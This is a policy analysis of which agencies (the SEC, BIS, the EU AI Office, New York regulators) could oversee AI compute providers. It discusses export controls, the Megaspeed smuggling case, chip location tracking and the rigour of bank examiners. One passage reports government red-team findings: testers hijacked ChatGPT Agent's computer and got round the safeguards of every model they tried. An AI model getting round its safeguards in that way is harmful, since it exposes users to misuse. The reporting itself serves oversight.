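In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended that companies define what they mean by AI, explain how their boards oversee it, and report how they use it where the effects are material. The committee complained of a "lack of consistency" that makes companies hard to compare, according to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025) reports that SEC Chairman Atkins rejected the idea at the same meeting, saying existing rules already require companies to report on AI if it is material.

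In March 2026, Atkins still argued that if the SEC adds a new disclosure item for each new technology, companies will bury important facts under unimportant ones. He has a point, since annual reports are already full of warnings that lawyers copy from year to year. But the committee had complained that investors couldn't compare companies, and a rule that lets each company decide what matters does little to fix that.

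SEC chairman Paul Atkins wants to punish false claims about AI. In 2024, before he became chairman, two investment advisers paid a combined $400,000 for exaggerating their use of it. The same law would apply to a compute provider that falsely told investors nobody could copy customers' models from its machines, so its lawyers would consider it safer to make no claim at all.

The SEC is trying to reduce what companies report. Its proposals would let them file one half-yearly report in place of three quarterly ones, and would excuse smaller companies from having an auditor test their financial controls. According to A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), newly listed companies of any size would also get lighter rules for at least five years. Some of these rules should become final in early 2027.

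The largest clouds are far too big to count as small, but a newly listed AI developer or specialised cloud would benefit just as its spending was growing fastest. Half-yearly reporting would also have changed the Nvidia case. Nvidia would not have had to file its November 2017 report, so investors would have had no figures for its autumn sales until the following February unless the company published them voluntarily.

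### Chips, leases and supplier guarantees

The SEC's model should work best on the money behind AI training, where the people at risk include many investors.

Depreciation, for example, has a large effect on profits. A company spreads the cost of its chips over the years it expects to use them. If it buys $60 billion of chips, it charges $10 billion a year against profit if it expects them to last six years, or $20 billion a year if it expects three. In 2025 Meta lengthened its estimate for servers to five and a half years, while Amazon cut its estimate for some of its equipment from six years to five because AI was developing so fast. Companies disclose these estimates, so investors can redo the calculation. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the SEC has questioned any of them, because its staff publish their letters only after a review ends.

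Future commitments are harder to see but still mostly public. In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal estimated that nine companies had about $3 trillion of AI spending and commitments that did not yet appear on their balance sheets. National Law Review's *Big Tech's AI Commitments* points out that journalists could calculate this total only because the companies had disclosed the contracts in their SEC filings. Meta's auditor, Ernst & Young, publicly flagged the accounting for Meta's Louisiana data centre, a joint venture with Blue Owl. According to Law Street Media's *Hard Questions for SEC about Google, Meta*, Ernst & Young accepted Meta's treatment but called the judgement about who controls the venture especially challenging. A securities lawyer has since asked the SEC for its records on the matter.

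Anthropic plans to list its shares, and a draft of its prospectus for new investors put its planned spending on computing at at least $518 billion over a decade. Anthropic had promised Google at least $111.1 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31.4 billion, however much computing it used, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. By November the commitments had grown to $895.4 billion through 2045.

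An overseer with no interest in share prices could also use these numbers. Microsoft's contract runs for about six and a half years, at roughly $4.8 billion a year. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, that would pay for about 180,000 chips running all year. If Microsoft reported a much smaller cluster to a regulator, the regulator would know to ask why. The contract doesn't show how much of the computing is used for training.

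The November prospectus also describes a supplier's guarantee. Banks and the investment firm Blackstone will finance a new company that buys chips and networking equipment from Broadcom, a chip designer, and leases them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom must cover the gap between 72.5 per cent of the amount outstanding and whatever the equipment sells for, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. If $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would owe $14 billion. It would probably have to pay when demand for chips is falling, since that is when an AI developer is most likely to default. The guarantee gives Broadcom another reason not to report Anthropic to anyone.

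But the SEC has loosened the rules for some of this finance. *SEC Exempts Data-Center Bonds From Key Securitization Rules* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, SEC staff decided that many bonds backed by data centres do not need the disclosures and protections required for similar bonds. One of those protections requires the seller to keep some of the debt. According to a Bloomberg report quoted by Powers in *Datacenters*, the staff reasoned that a data centre, unlike a car loan, isn't a financial asset that pays itself off over time. That may be legally correct, but buyers of these bonds will get less information and the sellers will have less to lose.

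### Mine safety in financial reports

Congress has tried using securities law to protect people who aren't investors. In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress then added a section to the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law it was writing, that requires mine owners that report to the SEC to include their safety records. They must list serious safety citations, proposed fines and deaths. If a government inspector finds an imminent danger, they must also disclose it publicly on a Form 8-K within four business days.

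All of this was already on the mine-safety agency's website, so *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) could test the effect of moving the same facts to a place where investors would notice them. The paper compares mines whose owners report to the SEC with mines whose owners don't, before and after the law. If both groups had been improving anyway, or if the disaster had scared everyone, safety should have improved by about the same amount in each.

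Safety improved more in the mines whose owners report to the SEC. A working-paper version, *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (2016), compares 2,726 of these mines with 23,533 others from 2002 to 2013. Relative to the other mines, safety citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11 per cent and injuries by 13 per cent. Productivity also fell in the coal mines, which added labour costs worth about 0.9 per cent of revenue.

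Inspectors could have caused part of the fall in citations by going easy on companies that would now suffer more from a bad record. But if they had been downgrading serious citations, minor citations, which stay out of financial reports, should have become more common, and they didn't. The two groups of mines had also followed similar trends before 2010 and reacted similarly to an earlier safety law that covered every mine.

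Investors did seem to care. When a company published a notice of imminent danger, its shares fell by 0.41 per cent on average, and mutual funds, especially those that promise to invest responsibly, reduced their holdings. Managers may also have paid more attention once they had to sign off on the safety record each quarter.

This is good evidence that disclosure to investors can protect other people, but there is little reason to expect the same from present disclosure rules for compute providers. Congress left the materiality test out of the mine rule, so a mine owner had to report a serious citation even if no shareholder would care. The citations also came from government inspectors, who visited every underground mine at least four times a year. Nobody visits AI data centres to check who could steal a model, and a compute provider that wrote its own citations would write very few.

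A comparable law for compute providers would therefore need an inspector to count serious and overdue weaknesses, and listed providers would have to publish those counts. The purpose of the mine-safety section was to change how mine owners behaved, so a similar law would conflict with the SEC's current view of disclosure. When the agency proposed in May 2026 to withdraw its rule on climate reporting, Atkins said that disclosure duties should "avoid the practical effect of dictating corporate behavior", according to Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Rescind the Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026).

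### Private companies, outsiders and secrets

A company without listed shares avoids most of these requirements. OpenAI has not had to publish annual reports as a private company, and a specialised cloud company can borrow billions from private lenders without any public filing. Some information still becomes public because listed suppliers and investors must report their large contracts and stakes. The SEC can also pursue private companies for fraud. In 2018 it charged Theranos, a private blood-testing company, with deceiving investors who had put in more than $700 million. But it acted after the money had gone, and a fraud case does not provide the regular information that a yearly report does. The objection is fairly weak for the largest compute providers, nearly all of which have listed shares, and much stronger for AI developers and smaller clouds.

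The more serious problem is that under the SEC's model, harm to outsiders counts only if it also hurts shareholders. Sometimes it does. In 2018 Google found a flaw in its social network, Google+, that had exposed users' private data, and decided not to tell the public. After the Wall Street Journal revealed this, shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell and investors sued. They argued, among other things, that Alphabet had told them in a quarterly report that there was no important change in its risks. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. The affected users had already settled their own lawsuit for $7.5 million.

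The threat of a $350 million settlement probably makes a cloud company's lawyers more careful about hiding a flaw, but it gives the company less reason to prevent harm that won't move the share price. Lawmakers can require companies to disclose particular facts even when they aren't material to investors, as they did for mines, but they have to know in advance which facts matter.

Publication can also help attackers. In November 2023 a criminal gang complained to the SEC that MeridianLink, a software company it claimed to have robbed, had not disclosed the attack. The incident rule had not yet taken effect, but the gang was already using it to threaten a victim that wouldn't pay. A notice of a stolen model could also alert other thieves to a vulnerability before the provider had fixed it.

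The rule has some protection against this, since companies can leave out technical details and ask for a delay. The delay works in practice, as the Justice Department twice let AT&T postpone announcing a huge theft of call records in 2024. But even a vague public report of an unrepaired weakness in a frontier AI data centre seems unwise. A system built to inform investors is poorly suited to the confidential reporting that bank supervisors use.

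### Who favours disclosure to investors

Supporters of this model disagree about how much companies should disclose. The Investor Advisory Committee wants more AI disclosure so that investors can compare companies. Atkins wants companies to disclose little beyond what is material, because he thinks heavy reporting duties discourage them from listing their shares. Neither position is mainly about AI safety.

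Christensen and colleagues come closest to a safety argument. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, they believe market forces can reduce socially harmful behaviour once regulators make the facts easy to find. This approach also costs the government little, since investors and their lawyers do much of the work.

Oversight through disclosure requires investors who care and can act. A shareholder who dislikes what a compute provider reports can sell, sue or vote. For decades, shareholders have also been able to put proposals to other shareholders in the company's own voting papers, and they have used them to ask technology companies for reports on AI. A&O Shearman reports that in September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish the federal rule that gives shareholders this right and leave the question to state law and the companies' own rules.

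## Agencies that already oversee chips, clouds and frontier AI

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports of technology with military uses, often decides whether foreign buyers can get Nvidia's best chips. The Federal Reserve and the SEC have no say in who buys them. BIS can refuse a sale, demand the seller's records, fine the seller, and put a foreign company on its Entity List, a blacklist of firms that need a licence for American goods and seldom get one. Its licensing officers, engineers and investigators know far more about chips and smuggling than a bank examiner does, but there are few of them. In 2024 BIS had about a dozen officers posted abroad to check on exports of every kind, from aircraft parts to AI servers.

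### Two proposals that lapsed

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies check the identity of every foreign customer and certify each year that they were doing so. They would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer was about to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal exempted American customers. Heim and colleagues used the proposal as their case study and wanted to extend it to Americans whose computing use reached frontier levels.

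In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed requiring quarterly reports from any US company that planned a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, or that owned a cluster able to perform 10²⁰ operations per second. Such a cluster would need about 100,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second. BIS would then have sent the company questions about its security, its safety tests and who held the model's weights. It expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies. If the developer and the cluster's owner were different companies, an official could have compared their reports.

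Commerce finalised neither proposal. The reporting rule depended on President Biden's revoked AI order. The identity check had a firmer basis, an order President Trump signed in January 2021, but it lapsed too.

### Renting restricted chips

US rules have for some years barred companies headquartered in China from buying the most advanced AI chips, but did not clearly bar them from renting the same chips in data centres owned by others. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

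On 16 November 2026 BIS issued an interim rule against this, which took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that will give companies from China, Russia, Iran or about 20 other places access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of a chip's power. That limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40 per cent utilisation, 750 H100s would need more than a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so the rule covers customers far below the frontier.

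Suppose Nvidia sells 5,000 H100s to a data-centre company in Japan that plans to rent 1,000 of them to a firm whose parent is in Shenzhen. Nvidia needs a licence if it knows of the plan, and it can't protect itself by not asking. BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the supplier must resolve the matter before shipping anything, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the Japanese company discovers its tenant's Chinese ownership only after delivery, it must get a licence itself for the chips it already has. Data centres that had such customers before the rule must get a licence within 90 days, by about 17 February 2027, to keep serving them.

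The limit applies to capacity, so BIS doesn't have to distinguish training from other work. The only exemption is for "commercial recommender systems", which rank products or posts for users. A data centre using this exemption must be sure that its customer does nothing else with the chips, but providers usually can't see how customers use them.

Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence whatever their use, unless the recipient is an American company or belongs to one. In that case, the supplier must still send BIS a monthly report of who received which chips, how many and how powerful they are. These reports will give BIS a running count of the AI chips that American companies add in the five countries, which an overseer of training runs could use as a starting point for its compute accounting. Malaysia's trade minister has also announced that data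 centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, which officials could check against each other.

BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to have a rule at all. The Treasury's role matters to the choice between financial regulators. The department enforces US sanctions and anti-money-laundering rules, and much of that work involves finding out who owns shell companies. The new rule relies on the same skill, since it requires suppliers to ask who ultimately owns a data centre's customers. It does not require them to ask whether the data centre is solvent or what it has told its shareholders. Financial-crime enforcement is a third tradition in financial regulation,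 and it has so far produced more oversight of compute providers than the other two.

BIS's legal authority over rentals of computing power is uncertain. The agency used to advise that these rentals weren't exports, because the provider ships nothing to the user, and a company challenging its authority can cite that advice. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it authority over such rentals. The House passed the bill, but it hasn't become law. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules already covered some rentals, including those where a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it wants companies that broke those rules to report themselves.

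For frontier AI, the larger limitation is that BIS controls who gets computing power but is little concerned with how approved customers use it. An American developer needs no licence to train a dangerous model in Virginia. The November rule also repealed a control on exporting advanced models' weights, part of the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had never enforced.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, was once a large Nvidia customer. It began in 2023 as an offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company, and committed to buying about $2 billion of Nvidia chips, according to a New York Times investigation summarised by Shilov in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia*. US officials suspected that some of its chips were being sent on to China.

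The Department of Justice (2026) and Commerce gave the official account of the Megaspeed investigation in a joint statement on 17 November. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June its agents inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officials and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month, and the Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) points out that the statement announced no charges and gave no reason for Nvidia's decision.

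The handover from Commerce to Justice is less clear. The New York Times reported that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the investigators in August 2025 to ask about the case. He told them that Jeff Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, had given him permission. The investigators refused to meet him, and some worried about the contact because they hadn't ruled out Nvidia as a subject of the inquiry. Kessler told them to follow the regulations. The Justice Department later asked Commerce to stop work and transfer the case. Despite its headline, NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened* cautions that these events don't establish that Nvidia caused the transfer or received favourable treatment.

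According to IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe Into Firm*, other agencies had reportedly proposed adding Megaspeed to the Entity List, but Commerce had not done so. Commerce says it followed proper procedure.

On 29 October 2026 the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. He acknowledged an affair on 8 November and resigned on 12 November. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November after Trump lobbied the directors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The spying claim remains unproven. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had reached no conclusion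 about it. China calls the claim groundless.

Commerce put Megaspeed and six companies linked to it on the Entity List on the day Jensen Huang returned. The government needs only reasonable cause to believe that a company is a risk to US security or foreign policy, so the listing is not a finding of guilt. Megaspeed denies breaking the law and says that inspections by the US, Malaysia and Nvidia found no violations. It reportedly rented computing power to Chinese customers such as Alibaba, which was not clearly illegal at the time.

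Nvidia's own checks on Megaspeed look weak, though not useless. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before the government blacklisted it, but only around the time that Commerce demanded Nvidia's sales records and inspected Megaspeed, which had already imported billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia equipment. When the New York Times published its allegations in October 2025, Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had any ties to China, even though it had cut the company off four months earlier, possibly for another reason. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to know whether Nvidia had made a "robust effort" to check what he called obvious shell companies, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

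The Commerce Department had evidence, or at least suspicions, before anyone else and took the longest to act publicly. A criminal investigation can be a good reason to wait, because blacklisting warns the suspect. But the department also promotes American exports, and its leaders answer to a president who lobbied for Nvidia's chief executive. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings linked to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'* reports that The New York Times has also alleged that he tried to weaken chip restrictions, and that a company planning to serve a Chinese technology giant from Malaysia is a client of Cantor Fitzgerald, the firm he used to lead and his sons now run. These are allegations, and the investigations may clear him.

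The department had added nobody to the Entity List for more than a year before 23 November. By May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped by then. A rule published in the Federal Register in January lets Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips go to China case by case. It requires an independent laboratory to test the chips' performance, but the exporter certifies that the customer has adequate security. After Megaspeed, it would probably be better for an independent body to check the customer's security and for the exporter to certify the chips' performance.

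It is also unclear how much the blacklisting achieves. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, pointed out that Commerce had left out a designation called Footnote 4, which extends a listing to more foreign-made goods. Nvidia's chips are mostly made in Taiwan, so he expected the listing to have almost no effect. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disagrees, because another rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made, and BIS will presumably refuse Megaspeed a licence for them now that it is listed. That seems right for advanced chips, but it leaves a gap for less powerful ones.

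### Tracking chips after the sale

On 30 November Nvidia announced that specialised AI clouds outside the US would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the identity and location of chips. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could use the results in its inspections. Nvidia also promised to keep visiting customers' sites (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

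One way to verify a chip's location is to time its reply to a trusted server. A server in Singapore sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns it with a cryptographic signature that only that chip can produce. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives within five milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away, so it can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, because networks are often slow, and a chip that stops replying may have been smuggled or may just be broken. In those cases, someone still has to inspect in person.

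Nvidia and other companies had objected, through an industry group, that chip tracking was untested and might not be feasible. The software now runs on more than 100,000 chips, about as many as one large training cluster contains. Nvidia hasn't disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what happens to a customer that refuses, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia is also hiring a chief compliance officer, who will report directly to Jensen Huang.

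Location checks are useful against smuggling but not against rental, because a forbidden customer can use a chip remotely while it stays where it should be. Nvidia has separately tried to limit rental by telling data-centre operators in early November that 51 per cent of their business must come from companies that aren't Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. A very large data centre could comply and still rent many thousands of chips to Chinese developers, far more than the new federal rule allows without a licence.

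Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by 4 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to attach it and two other bills to the annual defence bill. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to advanced chips. The other, the Match Act, concerns chipmaking machines.

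Congress still has to pass the defence bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century. Last year Nvidia and the White House got a chip measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from the same bill. This time Nvidia has asked Congress to give the remote-access rules a statutory basis. These changes would add to Commerce's powers, weeks after lawmakers of both parties criticised how the department had used its existing powers.

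### Agencies that oversee the models

Other agencies oversee frontier AI without controlling chips. Their powers over developers differ widely, but none has much power over a company that only rents out computing.

| Agency | What it may demand from a developer | What it may demand from a company that only rents out chips |
|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Nothing; developers give access voluntarily | Nothing |
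| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing; developers give access voluntarily | Nothing |
| EU AI Office | Documents, access to the model, safety measures, withdrawal from the market | Nothing under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models |
| New York's new AI office | Ownership details, a published safety framework, incident reports | Nothing |

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Its small technical staff tests models for misuse in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In 2025 the staff found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. By combining the flaws with another attack, the testers could take control of the agent's computer about half the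 time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

The UK's AI Security Institute is larger, with more than 100 technical staff. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, and its experts had found ways round the safeguards of every system they tried to break. But the time the experts needed to defeat safeguards against biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

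No central bank or securities regulator has people who do this routinely. But both institutes depend on developers' goodwill for early access, so they have the same reason to be polite as private evaluators who want repeat access. They also test models rather than the data centers that run them, and neither example would have revealed whether the cloud company hosting the model had lost a signing key.

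The US Commerce Department contains both the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which has authority over chip exports, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models. They are separate bodies working under different laws. CAISI could advise BIS on what a customer might train with a given number of chips, but if CAISI found that an American model was dangerous, that finding wouldn't give BIS a right to inspect the American data centre where the model runs.

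### The EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office has the strongest legal powers over frontier models of any agency in this section. Developers' duties under the AI Act began in August 2025, and the Office can enforce them from 2 August 2026. For models already on the market before the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

The Office can now demand documents from a developer and test its model, through the ordinary interface or with access to the source code. It may appoint outside experts to do this testing. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. A developer that breaks the rules can face a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's financial authorities, by contrast, can't fine a cloud company for ignoring a recommendation.

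Before it had these powers, the Office mostly wrote guidance. It organised a code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply. Most of the large American developers signed it, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Commission's guidelines let developers estimate their training computation with an error of up to 30 per cent. An error that large could decide whether the strictest duties apply to a developer that calculates 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, though it matters little for a run of 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

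The cloud company's records would be an obvious way to check such an estimate, but the Office addresses its demands to the developer. It does the same for security. A developer that rents the infrastructure the Act tells it to protect has to obtain both the protection and proof of it through its contract with the cloud provider. A small developer may struggle to get either from a very large provider.

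The Office has well over 100 staff, including lawyers, policy officials and technical specialists, but only some of them work on frontier models. They have less enforcement experience than BIS or a banking supervisor because their powers are so new.

### New York's financial regulator

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act creates an AI oversight office within the state's financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing on changes that included the new office. The legislature enacted those changes in 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

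The law applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the office within 72 hours, and file an ownership statement with it. The office will publish a yearly report and can write rules. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which are very small amounts for a company the size of Google.

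The law doesn't apply to companies simply because they provide compute. Google is subject to it because it develops Gemini, not because it rents out chips. A specialised cloud provider that trains no models of its own has no duties under the law.

The Department of Financial Services doesn't fit neatly into either tradition, because it both supervises the soundness of state-chartered banks and insurers and protects their customers. Since 2017 it has required the firms it regulates to run cybersecurity programmes, certify each year that they comply, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Its staff have therefore spent years reading incident reports and deciding whether to believe a company's certificate. That experience is useful for the new job, although a bank's report of a stolen password is probably easier to judge than a developer's report of a model behaving strangely.

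New York may also have to defend the law in court. In January 2026 the Justice Department formed a task force to challenge state AI laws, and its newer Super Intelligence Task Force will take over that work, according to the founding memorandum described by National Law Review (2026).

### Who would oversee what under the federal proposals

Heim and colleagues would have the Commerce Department run their scheme for cloud companies. They compare compute providers to airlines, which must keep records, check passengers' identities and turn some away. A regulator also oversees airlines, and someone would have to carry out the proposed spot checks on compute providers. Heim and colleagues also want the duties to cover companies that supply their own compute, so that a developer can't avoid them by classing a training run in its own data centre as internal use.

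Commerce was the natural choice in 2024, when it was already drafting both of its proposals. The Megaspeed case raises doubts about that choice, because spot checks do little good if a provider's lawyers can approach the inspectors through their boss, or if people suspect that they can. But the Justice Department has been in charge of the case since late 2025 and hasn't announced charges against Megaspeed either, so the case doesn't show that another agency would have done better.

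Congress is working on chips and models separately. The chip bills would give the Commerce Department new powers, sometimes with congressional oversight. As introduced, the AI Overwatch Act would require the department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain sales, so that lawmakers could pass a resolution to block them. According to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026), the Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce require licences for remote use of chips that could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy.

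The main House bill on model safety, the FRONTIER Act, places its duties on developers. Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published a revised outline on 19 November. It would set a federal minimum for safeguards and let states enforce laws that are at least as protective, so New York could probably keep its office. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not yet agreed to the changes.

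Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and some of them want a new committee to coordinate AI legislation. Several incoming committee leaders oppose this because they would lose jurisdiction. In the Senate, the Banking Committee already has much of the relevant jurisdiction. It handles legislation on the Federal Reserve, the SEC and export controls, which is why its chairman had to approve the chip bills and why Jensen Huang testified there on 3 December. In the House, the Financial Services Committee oversees the Federal Reserve and the SEC, and the Foreign Affairs Committee handles export controls.

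## How a regulator's expertise changes what oversight finds

Whichever committee writes the law, someone at an agency will have to read the compute providers' reports. Suppose a specialised AI cloud reports that a customer used 50,000 chips for 60 days at 30 per cent utilisation. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, the total is about 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is under a reporting threshold of 10²⁶. The company also says that the site drew 92 per cent of its maximum power on average, that the meters recorded nothing for nine hours on day 41 because of maintenance, and that this customer provides 45 per cent of its revenue.

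Nothing here is obviously wrong. What the agency does next probably depends on who opens the file.

### Three readers of one report

Expertise could affect what a regulator chooses to inspect, whether it recognises a fault, how serious it judges the fault to be, whether it gets the company to cooperate, and which remedy it picks. The table below is based on reasoning about an invented report, not on a study, and its three readers are general types.

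| | Bank examiner | Securities lawyer | Computer engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What to inspect** | The dependence on one customer | What the company has told investors about that customer | The power figure, which looks high for 30 per cent utilisation |
| **Recognising a fault** | Treats the nine-hour gap as a failure of controls | Checks whether the company has publicly claimed to monitor its machines all the time | Looks for network traffic during the gap |
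| **Judging its gravity** | Asks whether the same failure could affect other customers | Asks whether a shareholder would care | Works out that at 40 per cent utilisation the run passes 10²⁶ FLOP |
| **Winning cooperation** | Talks to managers in private and comes back next quarter | Demands documents, and meets the company's lawyers | Talks shop with the site's engineers and may get the raw logs |
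| **Choosing a remedy** | A deadline and a follow-up visit | A corrected statement and perhaps a penalty | A second meter that the company doesn't control |

The engineer is the most likely of the three to suspect that the report is false. Anyone can redo the multiplication, but the examiner and the lawyer would first have to know that 30 per cent is an odd figure for a site drawing so much power. (It's only odd. Cooling uses power too, and chips can draw a lot of it while doing little useful work.)

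An engineer working alone would probably do worse later on. Getting logs from a reluctant company takes some knowledge of what an official may lawfully demand, and a remedy is of little use if the company can overturn it in court. Bank examiners also return repeatedly, so they would find out whether the meters need nine hours of maintenance every quarter.

Real agencies mix these skills. Bank supervisors employ specialists in information technology, and the SEC employs accountants and economists as well as lawyers. But having an engineer on staff won't help if she never sees the report, or sees it only after the agency has closed the case.

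Economists have often modelled a regulator as knowing less than the company by some fixed amount, as Macher, Mayo and Nickerson point out in *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, their paper on the US Food and Drug Administration. The 2011 version examines regulators' efforts to close the gap and the differences between regulators. Expertise is hard to study because agencies that differ in skill usually also differ in their legal tasks and in their staff's reasons to be strict or lenient.

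### Two examiners at the same bank

Usually a strict regulator and a lenient one oversee different companies, so nobody can tell whether differences in their findings come from the regulators or the companies. State-chartered American banks are an exception. Since the mid-1990s, state and federal examiners have taken turns examining many of them every 12 or 18 months, on a schedule that doesn't depend on how the bank is doing. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used this rotation to compare how the two rated the same bank under the same rules.

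Bank examiners give ratings from 1 (sound) to 5 (close to failure). A 2013 draft paper covering 1996 to 2010 reports that federal examiners made 62 per cent of the downgrades, and 69 per cent of those that took a bank to 3 or worse. State examiners made 55 per cent of the upgrades. On average, a bank's rating therefore worsened when the federal team came and recovered when the state team did. The difference was largest in the score for management quality, where examiners have the most room for judgement.

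The banks' later performance suggests that federal examiners were right to be stricter. Banks that they had rated worse than state examiners did were more likely to end up in severe distress, and the likelihood was 40 per cent higher when the gap between the two ratings was one standard deviation wider. After a federal examination, banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital, without slowing their lending. Some began tidying up their accounts in the two quarters before a federal examination was due, so the true difference between the examiners may be larger than the difference in their ratings.

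Agarwal and colleagues then asked why state examiners were softer. Their figures, each for a change of one standard deviation, allow a rough comparison of skill and incentive as explanations.

| Change in the state | How much softer state examiners became, relative to federal ones |
|---|---|
| Higher unemployment | About 50 per cent |
| Slower growth in house prices | About 20 per cent |
| Less of the budget spent on training examiners | About 10 per cent |

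States where a larger share of examiners had over five years' experience were also less lenient. The number of examiners per bank made no clear difference, and neither did the department's budget relative to the assets it oversaw.

Training and experience seem to matter, but the state of the local economy matters more. When a state official shuts a weak bank in a recession, the state loses jobs and loans, and a federal official has less reason to worry about those losses. The result for training is also less certain, because states' training budgets were not set at random, and a state that trains its examiners well may run its whole banking department well. The published version is more cautious than the draft and says that differences in resources explain the gap only "to some extent".

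The bank examiners in this study all used the same rating scale and rulebook, yet federal examiners downgraded banks nearly twice as often as state examiners. If differences that large can arise within one profession, whether an agency hires central bankers, securities lawyers or engineers may matter less than whom it answers to. Data centres pay a large share of local taxes in parts of northern Virginia, so a state regulator there would face much the same pressure to be lenient as a state bank examiner in a recession, however good its engineers were. The Commerce Department has a similar problem because it promotes the exports it also restricts.

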